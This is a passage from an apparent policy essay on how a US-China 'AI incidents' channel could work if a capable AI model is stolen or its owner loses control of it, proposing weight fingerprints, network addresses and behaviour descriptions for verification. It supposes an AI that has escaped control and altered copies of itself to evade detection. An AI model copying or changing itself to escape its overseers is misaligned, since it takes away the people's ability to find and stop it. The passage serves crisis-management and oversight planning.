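The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 might serve, although Kelly and colleagues note that the presidents' summit ended without a formal AI agreement. ChinaTechNews reports that the White House said the channel was for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government said it was for "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two terms probably mean the same thing. Neither term specifies how serious an incident must be before either government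 uses the channel. The governments also agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

A call asking China to shut down one of its largest data centres could look much like the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors described. Chinese officials would want evidence they could check themselves. American engineers could send a digital fingerprint of the stolen model, a short number calculated from the file of weights. Chinese providers could search their own disks for a matching file without letting any Americans in, and the fingerprint would not reveal the model. The search would miss an encrypted copy or one the AI had altered even slightly, so the engineers would also need to send network addresses and a description of how the AI behaves.

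The channel may matter even if every copy is in the United States. If China learned from its spies that an American company had lost control of a very capable AI, it might consider attacking the data centre. An early call saying that the owner was already cutting the power would give Beijing a reason to wait. American officials would have to weigh the benefit of calling against the risk of a leak, as they did before the attack on Islamic State's servers, and they might be reluctant to admit the problem to a rival.

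Nobody knows how long such a call would take to produce a result. The two governments could find out with little effort by exchanging the fingerprint of a harmless file and timing how long each takes to get its largest providers to search for it.
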